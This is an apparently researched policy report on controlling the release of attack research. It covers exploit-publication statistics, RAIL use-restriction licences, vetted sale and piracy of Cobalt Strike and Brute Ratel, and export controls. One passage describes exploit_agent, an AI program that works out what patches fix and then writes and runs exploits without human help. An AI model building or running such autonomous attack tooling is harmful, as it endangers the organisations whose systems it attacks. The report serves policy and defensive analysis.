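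Volume 7 of *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021), by Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, covers 59,695 security flaws published from 2017 to 2020. It uses repair records from nearly 500 organisations and attacks detected by the security company Fortinet and others. Kenna, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the study and supplied data, and Cyentia, a research company, did the analysis. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of those without it.

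| | Share of all flaws | Share of these that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|
| With public exploit code | 6.5% | 20% |
| Without public exploit code | 93.5% | 2.6% |

Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread over 6 times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote computer, there was nearly 30 times as much activity.

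When exploit code came out before the software maker's patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first. The study found that companies did not repair their systems sooner when the code came first, although supporters of early release argue that they do. The average repair time in the first year was 63 days when the code came first and 53 when the patch did. Security companies also tended to produce detection rules later when the code came first.

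Cyentia and Kenna concluded that publishing exploit code before a patch helps attackers more than defenders. They tested whether early code sped up repairs or detection, but not whether the flaws with public code had been more attractive to attackers from the start. They therefore had not ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks, although they claimed to have done so.

Selection could produce this gap, because researchers and attackers may both prefer flaws in widely used software. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of 10,000 flaws are attractive to both groups. Attackers exploit 30% of the attractive flaws and 1% of the others, whether or not public code exists. Researchers publish code for 500 of the attractive flaws and 300 of the rest. Attackers will then exploit 153 of the 800 flaws with code, or 19%, and 237 of the 9,200 without, or 2.6%. This is almost exactly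 the gap in the real data, even though the code in the example has no effect.

The 98 days could be misleading in a similar way. Sometimes exploit code appears before a patch because a researcher has published what attackers were already doing with the flaw, so the early attacks caused the publication. Detection may also inflate the fifteenfold difference, since a security company that has the exploit code can more easily write a rule that recognises the attack.

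Following the same flaws over time avoids part of this problem. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* (Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, 2018), a study of 94,597 flaws, found that detected attacks rose fivefold when exploit code came out. A flaw is just as attractive the day before the code comes out, so selection can't easily explain a sudden jump. But half of all exploits in the study appeared within two weeks of the flaw's own publication, so news of the flaw may have caused some of the increase.

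Disclosing a flaw can, on its own, greatly increase attacks on it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a study by Bilge and Dumitras, who used records from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and their volume then rose by up to 100,000 times. The sample is small and "up to" refers to the most extreme case, but a rise that large in attacks on a single flaw can't plausibly be explained by differences between flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites two further studies, from 2006 and 2015, in which disclosure made attacks more frequent in the short run or made them happen sooner.

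In December 2025, attackers used public code for exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites, to attack more than 50 organisations within hours, according to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. The author still favours publishing such code.

Defenders can use exploit code too. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a system that turns it into rules for finding intruders in a company's logs. Of the 45 flaws the researchers tested, 37 already had a published rule. For 33 of those, exploit code had been available to attackers for a median of 22 days before the first rule was published. A faster way of writing rules could have removed much of that delay.

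Together, these studies make it likely that publishing exploit code increases attacks, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The effect also has limits, since nobody detected attacks on four fifths of the flaws with public code, and about two thirds of the flaws that attackers did use had no public code.

It's uncertain how much of this applies to adversarial attacks. In the Cyentia and Kenna study, the harm was greatest when the code came out before the patch. A classifier has no complete patch, so published attack code is always early in that sense. But attackers have much less reason to hurry, because fooling a classifier usually gets a spammer one more picture on a website, while a software flaw can give an intruder control of a whole company's computers.

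### Ease of use, raw power and unrecorded successes

Attackers in all these records preferred what was easy to use. The phishers blurred logos, malware authors copied libraries that worked straight away, and the groups that Google watches downloaded complete frameworks. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020, updated 2026) describes an AI-assisted break-in to Mexican government systems in which the attacker used publicly available tools. Attackers even steal or crack commercial tools that suppliers sell only to approved customers, such as Cobalt Strike.

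This suggests that packaging a new adversarial attack matters more than reducing the number of queries it needs. A paper that cuts the queries from 200 to 60 probably won't interest a phisher who gets by with a blurred logo. A free program that uses the same attack to alter a picture the user supplies might interest them, particularly if detectors can read blurred logos by then. A packaged attack reaches many more people in the Goldilocks zone, the range of skill in which a publication makes the most difference.

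A tool's difficulty may not protect as well as it did when Litvak studied it, because a criminal with a program that writes and runs exploits doesn't need to understand the tool. Google's November report describes one such program, exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed server. NTN24 explains that the program connects to several language models, compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, works out what the patch repaired, then writes an exploit and runs it without human help. Google says that language models are especially good at this because they can concentrate on a few sources, such as release notes, security research and public exploit code.

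The same could happen with adversarial attacks. A language model that can write an exploit from a patch can probably write a working attack from a paper's pseudocode, in which case withholding the code gains little time. So far, though, the programs in Google's report attack ordinary software. Machine-written code also doesn't always work. After PHP, a programming language for websites, received two patches on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, most of them probably written by language models, and defenders had to sort out which ones worked.

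All this evidence is limited to attacks that someone noticed. When an altered image gets past a filter, the filter records it as harmless, and usually nobody looks at it again. Crude attacks are therefore more likely than clever ones to end up in the records. Even someone who did look again might not recognise the method. Apruzzese and colleagues end their paper with the remark that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients" but that nobody can prove it yet, and they call for better forensic techniques.

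Some attackers may still be using optimised phishing pages. Even if the researchers could have recognised such a page on sight, finding none among 100 would be consistent with a true share of up to about 3%. The share could be higher among pages that the detector had confidently passed as harmless. An operator could measure it by paying people to check a random sample of the inputs its classifier accepts. Most of the money would be spent on checking harmless pictures, which may be why so little evidence of this kind is public.

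## Use-restriction licences on code and models

Attackers prefer tools that already work, so the code is probably the riskiest thing an attack researcher releases. A use-restriction licence is the easiest way to attach conditions to it, because the author only has to add a text file. Whether the licence reduces misuse depends on what the author can legally forbid and on how many would-be misusers comply.

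### From copyright to a ban on misuse

The person who writes a program, or their employer, automatically owns the copyright in it. Others need permission, called a licence, to copy, change or distribute the program. Software companies have long limited their licences, for example to internal use or to certain countries. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) proposed using licence limits to forbid harmful uses of AI systems.

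One example in use is the licence for StarCoder, a model that writes program code. BigCode, an open research project, built the model and wrote the licence. The text in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement* requires users to avoid a list of banned uses as a condition of the permission. Someone who uses the model for a banned purpose therefore has no permission to copy or modify it, and may infringe copyright by doing so. The user also agrees by contract to avoid the banned uses.

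A contract binds only those who agreed to it, while copyright also binds someone who got a copy from a friend. But copyright controls acts such as copying and distributing, not getting an image past a filter. The licence's use condition is the only link between that misuse and copyright, and a court might find the link too weak.

A user who breaches a licence can lose permission altogether. The licence for the software project ccBT (2025), for instance, lets the owner terminate it if a user breaks any term, and the user must then stop using the program and delete it. According to Contractor and colleagues, the owner can sue for both breach of contract and infringement.

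The conditions must also apply to copies of the code, or the first person to download it could republish it without them. Anyone who shares StarCoder or a modified version must therefore include the list of banned uses, or a similar list that serves the same purpose. In its *FAQ*, the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, compares this duty to copyleft, the rule in some open-source licences that modified versions must keep the original terms.

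### A rewrite needs no licence

Copyright protects a program's code but not the method it carries out. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, a law-review essay on who controls what AI systems learn, calls the exclusion of systems and processes "a deliberate boundary" of copyright. This is the main gap in use-restriction licences for attack research. A programmer who writes a new program from the algorithm described in Liu and colleagues' paper has copied none of their code, and so doesn't need their licence.

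The licence therefore restricts people who can only run a finished program much more than people who can write one themselves or have a language model write it.

A patent could cover the method itself, so it would also apply to rewritten code. The StarCoder licence permits use of any relevant patents that its contributors hold. Patents take years, cost money in every country where the inventor wants one, and are hard to get for mathematical methods. In much of the world, an inventor who has already published the method can't patent it.

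Use restrictions have a weaker legal basis for trained models than for code. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that copyright largely doesn't cover model weights, because courts could see them as a purely functional procedure for turning inputs into outputs. The owner would then have to rely mainly on the contract, which may also fail because US federal copyright law can override state-law claims that interfere with it. McCabe argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that courts should hesitate to enforce contracts that substitute for rights copyright law has refused to grant.

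A researcher's claim to own attack code is less certain if a language model wrote most of it than if a person wrote it. Henderson and Lemley see little basis for AI companies to own what their models produce, and a researcher who only described the program she wanted may not own the result either.

### What the standard licences forbid

Most of these licences are Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, which grew out of a 2018 proposal. "Open" in the name means anyone may use, change and share the material free of charge, even commercially, as long as the use restrictions stay attached. A final letter shows what the licence covers: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. The RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses*, meant for people who publish papers, offer open and research-only versions for both models and code. An author who promises a "responsible" licence could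 mean any of these.

StarCoder's licence bans using the model "to generate and/or disseminate malware" or "any other content to be used for the purpose of Harming electronic systems". BigCode added this restriction when it adapted an earlier licence for general language models. In its view, the word "malware" implies an intention to do harm, so the ban should not apply to a security tester who writes a harmless imitation of a virus.

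It's much less clear whether the clause covers adversarial attacks. A criminal who alters a malicious file to get it past a detector and then sends it to a hospital is plainly disseminating malware. A spammer who alters a forbidden picture to get it past a website's filter may not be harming an electronic system, because the filter still works and has only misclassified the picture. But the licence's definition of harm includes financial damage, so a lawyer could argue either way.

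Authors could also choose a licence that does not cover the risks of their work. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Responsible AI Source Code License* reproduces a November 2022 version of the RAIL Initiative's licence for code. The licence forbids using the program to infer people's identity, make realistic fake media without a label, set health-insurance premiums or predict who will commit a crime. It has no clause on malware, breaking the law or evading filters. A team could attach this licence to an image attack and truthfully report using a responsible-use licence, even though it permits almost every misuse the team was worried about.

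The licence also contains a drafting error, which shows how little the text has been used in disputes. One penalty for misuse is a notice on the owner's website, for a year, stating that "this License was violated by the Licensor". The licensor is the owner, so the notice would name the wrong party. The sample licence that Contractor and colleagues printed contains the same error.

### How many developers use them

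McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023. They found that on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, RAIL licences covered 209 models in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, when they made up 24.0% of all models with a licence. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads, so many of the most popular models did not use them.

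McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 1.7 million models in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*. They report that 12.1% had RAIL licences and 61.5% had open-source ones. These must be percentages of the almost 650,000 models that had any licence, because 61.5% of 1.7 million would be about a million, which is more than the number of licensed models.

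| | January 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with any licence | 174,163 | almost 650,000 |
| RAIL share of these | 24.0% | 12.1% |
| RAIL models | 41,700 | about 79,000 |

The number of RAIL models thus nearly doubled, which McDuff and colleagues describe as growing adoption, but their share of licensed models halved. Some prominent developers have also dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model with use restrictions and its later R1 model under the MIT licence, an open-source licence which has none. The owners of Dolma, a large set of training text, made a similar change. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, moved to an open-source licence and then back to a restricted one.

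These figures describe models, but attack researchers mostly release code. The best evidence about code comes from an online tool run by McDuff and colleagues, which builds a licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. People used it to make 308 licences between March 2024 and May 2025, after the team had removed obvious tests. Nearly half covered source code, so some programmers want to restrict how others use their programs. However, they chose fewer restrictions for code than for models, and making a licence doesn't show that anyone published something under it. BigCode restricted the use of its StarCoder model but released the project's source code under Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions.

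In 2024 McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen use-restriction licences. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about how others would use it. One said that adapting a licence was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team lacked. Most groups that study adversarial attacks probably lack the same expertise and resources.

### Whether anyone obeys

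Adoption figures show what owners want, but there is much less evidence about what users do. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues called tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". A scanner can find a licensed program inside another project, but can't easily detect how people use it. McDuff and colleagues suggest hidden marks that identify a model or its output, though a programmer could strip these from attack code, as they could the telltale default values that Litvak recommended.

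They add that nobody had tested the clauses in court. Henderson and Lemley reported in the same year that users regularly broke such terms, but that no model creator had sought damages or a court order to enforce them, though some creators had suspended accounts on their own platforms. Henderson and Lemley suspect that the companies held back because they might lose.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences through 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects to measure whether the conditions stay attached. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the developers dropped restrictive clauses by releasing the application under permissive terms. The figure covers restrictive clauses in general, so the rate for bans on misuse could be higher or lower. If 35.5% of developers dropped the terms at each step of reuse,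 only about 42% of copies would still carry them after two steps and 27% after three.

Much of this is probably carelessness. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined models and datasets released under very permissive licences, which require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice. Of 462 items from large organisations, only 7 (1.5%) included both. None of the 116 from Google or the 133 from Meta did. If companies with large legal departments omit licence texts or notices, a hobbyist who copies an attack into a new repository may well do the same, and the next user will then never see the ban.

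Jewitt and colleagues built prototype software that checks almost 200 kinds of clause and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. It shows whether a project kept the ban in its licence, but not whether anybody broke it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences that disappear as models and data pass from one project to another, states that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". It recommends that owners who need compliance add a separate contract or control access.

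The licences may still have an effect. If a company drops a harmful product after its lawyer reads the terms, no court or website records it. Researchers could look for such effects by comparing how people used Stable Diffusion under its different licences, though the models and their popularity also changed over that period.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that criminals ignore the terms, and Contractor and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They expect the effect to come from organisations that check licences before using software and obey them to avoid expensive lawsuits. They also value licences as a signal that an owner takes ethics seriously, and hope that common clauses will create norms where no law exists yet.

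A use-restriction licence signals concern about misuse, which has some value in a field where many authors don't mention it. But adding a licence takes little effort, and Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that unenforced licences could add to "ethics washing", or looking responsible without changing anything.

Open-source developers object to use restrictions on principle. The Open Source Definition, the standard criteria for open-source licences, forbids discrimination against any field of use. Free-software supporters likewise insist on the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The RAIL Initiative replies that its licences are open in a looser sense, and explicitly states that they aren't open source.

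The GPL, a widely used copyleft licence, requires people who pass on modified code to pass on the same freedoms, so they can't add a ban on misuse. Attack code built on someone else's GPL code therefore can't carry a RAIL licence. ccBT combines the two licences, and its documentation confusingly says that users may modify and share the program under the GPL, then that the added RAIL licence permits neither. Apache 2.0, by contrast, lets people put modified code under new terms.

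The restriction also hinders legitimate users. The maintainers of an open-source testing library couldn't include a restricted attack without restricting part of the library, so small companies that rely on such libraries might have to do without the attack.

Vague wording is another problem. The best-known example is the licence of JSON, a format for exchanging data, which includes the clause "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues point out that most users can convince themselves they aren't doing evil. Specific clauses avoid this problem but leave some uses uncovered, as the source-code licence does with attacks. BigCode admits that it's hard to write restrictions that are neither too general nor too narrow, and asks users for comments.

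A general ban on illegal use, which StarCoder's list includes, is clear enough but adds little, because a fraudster already risks prison and a copyright claim is minor by comparison. The ban also covers whatever local law prohibits, which may include a protester's attempt to hide from face recognition.

Proponents answer the complaint about enforcement with remedies short of a lawsuit. The owner can write to the user, who may have broken the licence by mistake. If that fails, the owner can ask the site that hosts the material to remove it for breach of contract or copyright infringement. Contractor and colleagues also suggest public lists of violations and free legal help, since a volunteer can't easily sue a large corporation. The RAIL Initiative illustrates the first two remedies with invented cases, which don't show how often enforcement has worked in practice.

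If somebody packages attack code in an easy-to-use program for spammers and uploads it to a public site, a use-restriction licence gives the author legal grounds to have it taken down. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, as the makers of commercial hacking tools have found with pirated versions of their products.

Keeping the program on the owner's computers is the most effective remedy for misuse. BigCode notes that StarCoder has no built-in way to stop someone who has downloaded it from misusing it, whereas the owner of a hosted version can cancel a misuser's access key. Contractor and colleagues agree that ending a service is easier than going to court. In that case, however, the control comes from the hosting, and the licence only tells customers in advance which uses will end their access.

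The 2022 source-code licence is meant to give the owner similar power over downloaded copies. If a user breaches its terms, the owner may disable the program without notice through hidden instructions. Anyone with the source code can find and delete such instructions. A company's security team would be alarmed to find them in a program it was about to run on its network.

The objection that use restrictions deter honest users is harder to answer. Company lawyers already check open-source licences, and unusual clauses add to that work. Contractor and colleagues cite research finding that permissive licences attracted more contributors, sometimes drawing them away from rival projects with stricter terms. The RAIL Initiative concedes that switching to its licences may drive some users away. Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research, and would rather have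 legislators decide which uses of AI to ban.

Contractor and colleagues count legal review as an advantage because it leads organisations to stop themselves from breaking the licence terms. This helps when a company would otherwise have misused the material. But most users of attack code who have a legal department want to test their own systems, so legal review, the main mechanism for compliance, mostly affects defenders.

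### One attack, four users

Suppose a team publishes an attack that fools image classifiers within 20 queries and puts the code in a public repository. The licence contains StarCoder's malware clause and a ban on illegal use. The team adds its own clause forbidding attacks on a system without the operator's permission.

The licence allows a tester to use the code on their own company's image filter, since the company permits the attack. The tester must first ask the legal department, which has never seen the added clause and takes three weeks to approve it. A more cautious department would refuse, and the tester could then write the attack from the paper, at the company's expense, or use an older, weaker attack and overestimate the filter's robustness.

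An academic can compare the attack with her own by running both on classifiers she has downloaded. She can't test commercial services unless their operators agree, although such tests are a good way to put pressure on careless suppliers. If her program contains GPL code, she can't publish a version that combines it with the attack's code. She may not notice either restriction, since people often overlook much simpler terms.

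A careless start-up sells advertisers a service that adjusts rejected pictures until a website accepts them. Its founders think they are helping customers deal with annoying software. The malware clause probably doesn't cover the service, and the ban on illegal use may not either, but the clause the team wrote about attacks does. The founders might stop when they read it, or an investor's lawyer might find it and object. Otherwise, the team can complain to the company that hosts the service. A licence has the best chance of working on this kind of user, but only because the team wrote its own clause instead of copying a standard list. A determined start-up could still pay a programmer to write new code from the paper.

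An anonymous criminal might download attack code released under a use-restriction licence and use it to get fraudulent advertisements past a filter. This would breach the licence, but the team that released the code wouldn't know about it and would have nobody to sue. If the criminal shared the code on a private forum, the licence file probably wouldn't go with it.

The team could have chosen a research-only licence instead, which would change the outcome for only one of the four.

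| User | Licence with listed bans | Research-only licence |
|---|---|---|
| Company tester | May use it, after legal review | Probably needs separate permission |
| Academic | May use it on her own classifiers | May use it for research |
| Careless start-up | May not use it, and might obey | May not use it, and might obey |
| Anonymous criminal | May not use it, and ignores this | May not use it, and ignores this |

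The stricter licence excludes the tester and stops no one else whom the looser licence didn't already stop. However, it means the team doesn't have to anticipate every harmful use, and it would have prohibited the start-up's use even without the special clause.

The earlier model of the value of holding back can give a rough estimate of whether a licence is worthwhile. In its example, complete secrecy prevented 10 units of harm a month, and defenders lost 12 units of progress. If careless businesses cause 5% of the harm and half of them obey the licence, it prevents 0.25 units a month. If defenders lose a tenth of their progress to legal reviews and incompatible licences, or 1.2 units, the licence does more harm than good. If they lose only a hundredth, or 0.12 units, the licence is slightly worthwhile.

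All these percentages are invented, but the author has some influence over the defenders' loss. Lawyers approve a text more quickly if they have seen it before, which is a good reason to adopt standard clauses with limited room for changes, as McDuff and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their list of 22 common clauses includes one on malware but none on evading a classifier, so attack researchers would have to agree on a clause for that themselves.

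## Vetted sale and government licensing of hacking tools

A supplier that checks its customers can turn some of them away, unlike someone who releases a tool under a use-restriction licence. A government can forbid a sale altogether. Makers of offensive security tools have worked with both kinds of control for years, and their experience is the longest record of how licensing affects attack software.

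### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a program for security testers who have gained access to a company's network and want to see how far they can go. The tester installs an agent called Beacon on one computer. Beacon contacts a control server on the internet, which sends it commands to run programs, copy files and spread to other machines. Criminals need the same functions after a break-in, and Cobalt Strike saves them from writing their own.

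The hacking tool Cobalt Strike dates from 2012. Criminals used it so often that its publisher, now called Fortra, began vetting buyers, so they turned to pirated copies, according to Dark Reading's *Google Releases YARA Rules to Disrupt Cobalt Strike Abuse* (2022). In November 2020 someone posted the source code of version 4.0 on GitHub, a public site for program code. Two years later Google reported 34 cracked versions, which run without a valid licence. They ranged from a November 2012 release to version 4.7, released in 2022, according to Bitdefender. A Google engineer said they were as powerful as the paid product, though users couldn't easily upgrade them.

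In 2021, attackers used one of the pirated copies against Ireland's public health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* reports that hackers tried to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with pirated copies over two years. Microsoft also found state-backed groups from Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using them.

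Vetting could not affect copies already in circulation, but those copies were hard to upgrade, so defenders could look for old versions. According to IT World Canada's *YARA rules released to detect threat actors’ use of Cobalt Strike*, each release of Cobalt Strike usually has its own version of Beacon, and pirated copies are typically one release behind. Google therefore published 165 detection rules for the components of every version except the latest, which paying customers were most likely to use. A company that finds an older Beacon on its network can treat it as probably criminal. The rules miss cracked copies of the current version, which Google had also found, and they will flag honest testers who are slow to update.

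In March 2023 a US federal court gave Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share security warnings, permission to act against the control servers. They report a server to the internet company that hosts it or to a national response team. Once the server goes offline, the Beacons that depend on it can no longer receive commands. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes a larger operation in July 2024, led by Britain's National Crime Agency. Investigators reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and 593 of the addresses went offline.

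### What the 80% figure measures

In early 2025 Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, announced that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra didn't explain in the announcement how it counted them. The figure measures copies rather than attacks, but The Record's headline presented it as an 80% fall in "malicious use", and SecurityWeek's was *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years*. Fortra did claim that criminals were abusing the tool far less often, but gave no number for that.

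Counts published by other companies all fell, though by very different amounts. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on break-ins the company investigated. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) and Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) count control servers their analysts found on the internet.

| Company | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fortra | Unauthorised copies in use | Down 80% from 2023 to early 2025 |
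| Mandiant | Share of investigations involving Beacon | 28% in 2021, 15% in 2022, 10% in 2023, 5% in 2024, 2% in 2025 |
| Recorded Future | Cobalt Strike's share of servers for offensive security tools | About two thirds in 2024, just over half in 2025 |
| Bridewell | Cobalt Strike servers | More than 6,000 in 2024, 3,944 in 2025 |

Mandiant's figures are the closest to a measure of harm, because each investigation concerns a real intrusion. In them, the decline began before the takedowns. Beacon's share fell by 26 percentage points from 2021 to 2025, and half of that fall came in 2022, before anyone had a court order. Relative to the year before, the share dropped by 46% in 2022 but by only a third in 2023, when the takedowns started, so something else must have been driving criminals away. One likely cause is that security products had become good at recognising Beacon. Mandiant also describes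 intruders relying on functions already built into the victim's systems, which leave less for a virus scanner to find.

The counts include servers run by lawful testers as well as by criminals. Recorded Future attributes Cobalt Strike's smaller share partly to a slight fall in detections and partly to its analysts now tracking more rival tools. The fall of about a third that Bridewell reported is uncertain, since another passage of the same report gives a total of over 6,000 for 2025 too.

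Criminals may have changed tools, but most of the missing Cobalt Strike servers have no obvious replacement in Bridewell's data. The number of servers running Sliver, a free alternative, rose only from about 2,250 to 2,381. Sliver's share of the servers that Bridewell tracked rose from about 15% to 23.2% mostly because the total fell from over 15,000 to 10,272. Newer tools may account for some of the missing servers. AdaptixC2, which Bridewell began tracking during 2025, had more servers than several established rivals by the end of the year, and several ransomware gangs used it.

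Comparing countries gives another rough test. A US court order should have the most effect on servers in the United States. But assuming a 2024 total of 6,000, Bridewell's percentages imply that the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by about 27% there and 38% in China, which hosts the most. Lawful testers may run a larger share of the American servers, which would hide some of the takedowns' effect. The comparison also covers only the latest year of a campaign that began in 2023.

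Takedowns can come too late to prevent extortion. Fortra reports that servers now last less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Mandiant found that when victims of 2025 break-ins learned of them from the attackers, often through a ransom demand, the median time from intrusion to discovery was seven days. Many extortionists would thus have finished before losing their server, though they would still have to rent and set up another one. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) concluded that police action against criminal servers often had only a temporary effect.

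The crackdown probably reduced the use of pirated copies, but by much less than the full 80%. Criminals still use the tool. In its review of the first half of 2026, Recorded Future (2026) named Beacon among the software most often associated with what intruders do after a break-in.

### Brute Ratel

Brute Ratel does much the same job as Cobalt Strike. Its developer, Chetan Nayak, began selling it in December 2020 and focused on making it evade the programs companies use to watch for suspicious behaviour on their computers. According to Sophos' *The Phantom Menace*, he insisted that criminals couldn't pirate or abuse it as they had Cobalt Strike.

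Thomas's *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground* cites reports that some criminals first set up sham American companies to pass the licence check. Nayak could revoke the licence of any customer he caught, which is more control than the author of a public repository has. But he had to catch the customer first, and a customer who lost a licence could set up another sham company.

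On 13 September 2022 someone uploaded a working copy of version 1.2.2 of Brute Ratel to VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for analysis. Nayak blamed another security company, but BushidoToken, in *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground*, says the accusation was disproven and that nobody knows who uploaded the copy. A Russian-speaking group called Molecules removed the activation key requirement. The cracked copy passed through private chat groups and soon reached the main criminal forums, so vetting customers no longer controlled who could use that version.

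Thomas expected ransomware gangs to adopt Brute Ratel. In data from its customers' computers, Sophos found fewer than 20 detections of the tool from September 2022 to March 2023, excluding security tests. It detected Cobalt Strike thousands of times over the same period. Brute Ratel's users were mostly well-resourced attackers with a particular target, including those behind a spying campaign that the Polish government described and that allegedly had links to Russian intelligence.

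Sophos offers several explanations, which have different implications for licensing:

- The upload gave security companies a copy to study, and they quickly improved their detection. In that case the leak helped defenders, and restricted sale had previously kept useful material from them.
- Nayak's later protections may have stopped criminals cracking newer versions, so that only someone with a convincing front company could get one. This would count as a success for vetting.
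- Criminals complained about the interface, and free copies of Cobalt Strike still worked. Neither has anything to do with Brute Ratel's licence.

Nobody has separated these effects. Sophos also warns that its software sometimes blocked Brute Ratel as generic malware without identifying it, so the true number of attempts may be higher.

Prices suggest that the restrictions had a small effect. Criminal sellers asked up to $4,000 for a recent version, $1,000 more than Nayak charged. A ransomware gang can easily afford that, but a beginner with a free copy of Cobalt Strike has little reason to pay it.

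By 2025 Brute Ratel was still uncommon. Bridewell tracked 315 of its servers, compared with 2,381 for Sliver, which anyone can download. The gap is consistent with vetting slowing a tool's spread, but lawful testers also like free software. Cobalt Strike had more servers than either, even though its buyers are vetted too. Versions of both commercial products have leaked, but Cobalt Strike had been on the market for much longer, and many more criminals already knew how to use it.

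### Export licences

Suppliers decide which buyers to trust. Governments have tried to impose some of these decisions through export controls, which cover knowledge as well as goods.

The main agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods and apply it through their own laws. In December 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", largely because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The term covers software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also takes data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They exempted the software itself because otherwise a traveller with an infected laptop would have been exporting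 a controlled item.

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to put this into effect. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and security researchers objected strongly. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to explain how an attack on it works, and that explanation could count as controlled technology. A conversation between two colleagues in the same American office could also count if one was a foreign national. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. The rule would have delayed honest researchers but not criminals, who would have ignored it. The department dropped the draft, and the United States asked the other members for changes.

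In December 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to change its export controls on intrusion software. The controls on technology no longer apply to responding to an attack or to vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the people responsible for fixing a flaw about it. The members also narrowed the controls on tools to those for creating, delivering, or commanding and controlling intrusion software.

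The current US rule took effect in March 2022. It adopts the two exemptions and adds an exception that lets companies send controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception doesn't cover the most heavily sanctioned states, such as Iran and North Korea, and is much narrower for customers in China and Russia, especially government ones. Exporters can't use it if they know, or have reason to know, that the customer will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

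Most adversarial attacks on image classifiers seem to fall outside this definition. Altering one's own picture so that a website mislabels it doesn't take data from the website's computers or run instructions on them. An attack that gets malware past a machine-learning detector comes closer to meeting the definition, because the resulting file avoids detection and takes over a computer. A program built to produce such files might need a licence.

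US export rules don't apply to software and technology that someone has already published openly, so they stop applying to a controlled program once a team puts it on a public website. If the team instead sends the program privately to ten trusted testers abroad, it has to check whether an exception covers each of them. The rules thus make limited release more trouble than full publication, which works against efforts to reduce misuse. The exemption for disclosure helps when a team shares the program with vendors, because they can fix the flaws, but an academic who only wants to study the attack may not qualify.

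### The Pall Mall Process

The seller's government imposes export controls. The Pall Mall Process, a series of talks that Britain and France started in February 2024, also covers how states buy and use hacking tools. The talks deal with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, software vulnerabilities and hackers for hire.

*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) was the first substantial result of the Pall Mall Process, and its opening paragraph calls it "voluntary and non-binding". Twenty-one states signed at the start, according to AFCEA's *Regulating Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that 27 had signed by July 2026, and compares this with a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools.

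Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) summarises a study that found little evidence that any signatory had changed its behaviour. Seven signatories, including the United States, France and Germany, still had spyware companies or the technical infrastructure for such tools on their territory. These findings are early, since national laws take longer than a year to write. Lawfare raises more lasting objections, that the organisers talk about "responsible use" without making clear how to measure it, and that regulation may push part of the market underground. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* predicts that the industry will split into companies that serve the signatories and companies that serve governments likely to abuse the tools.

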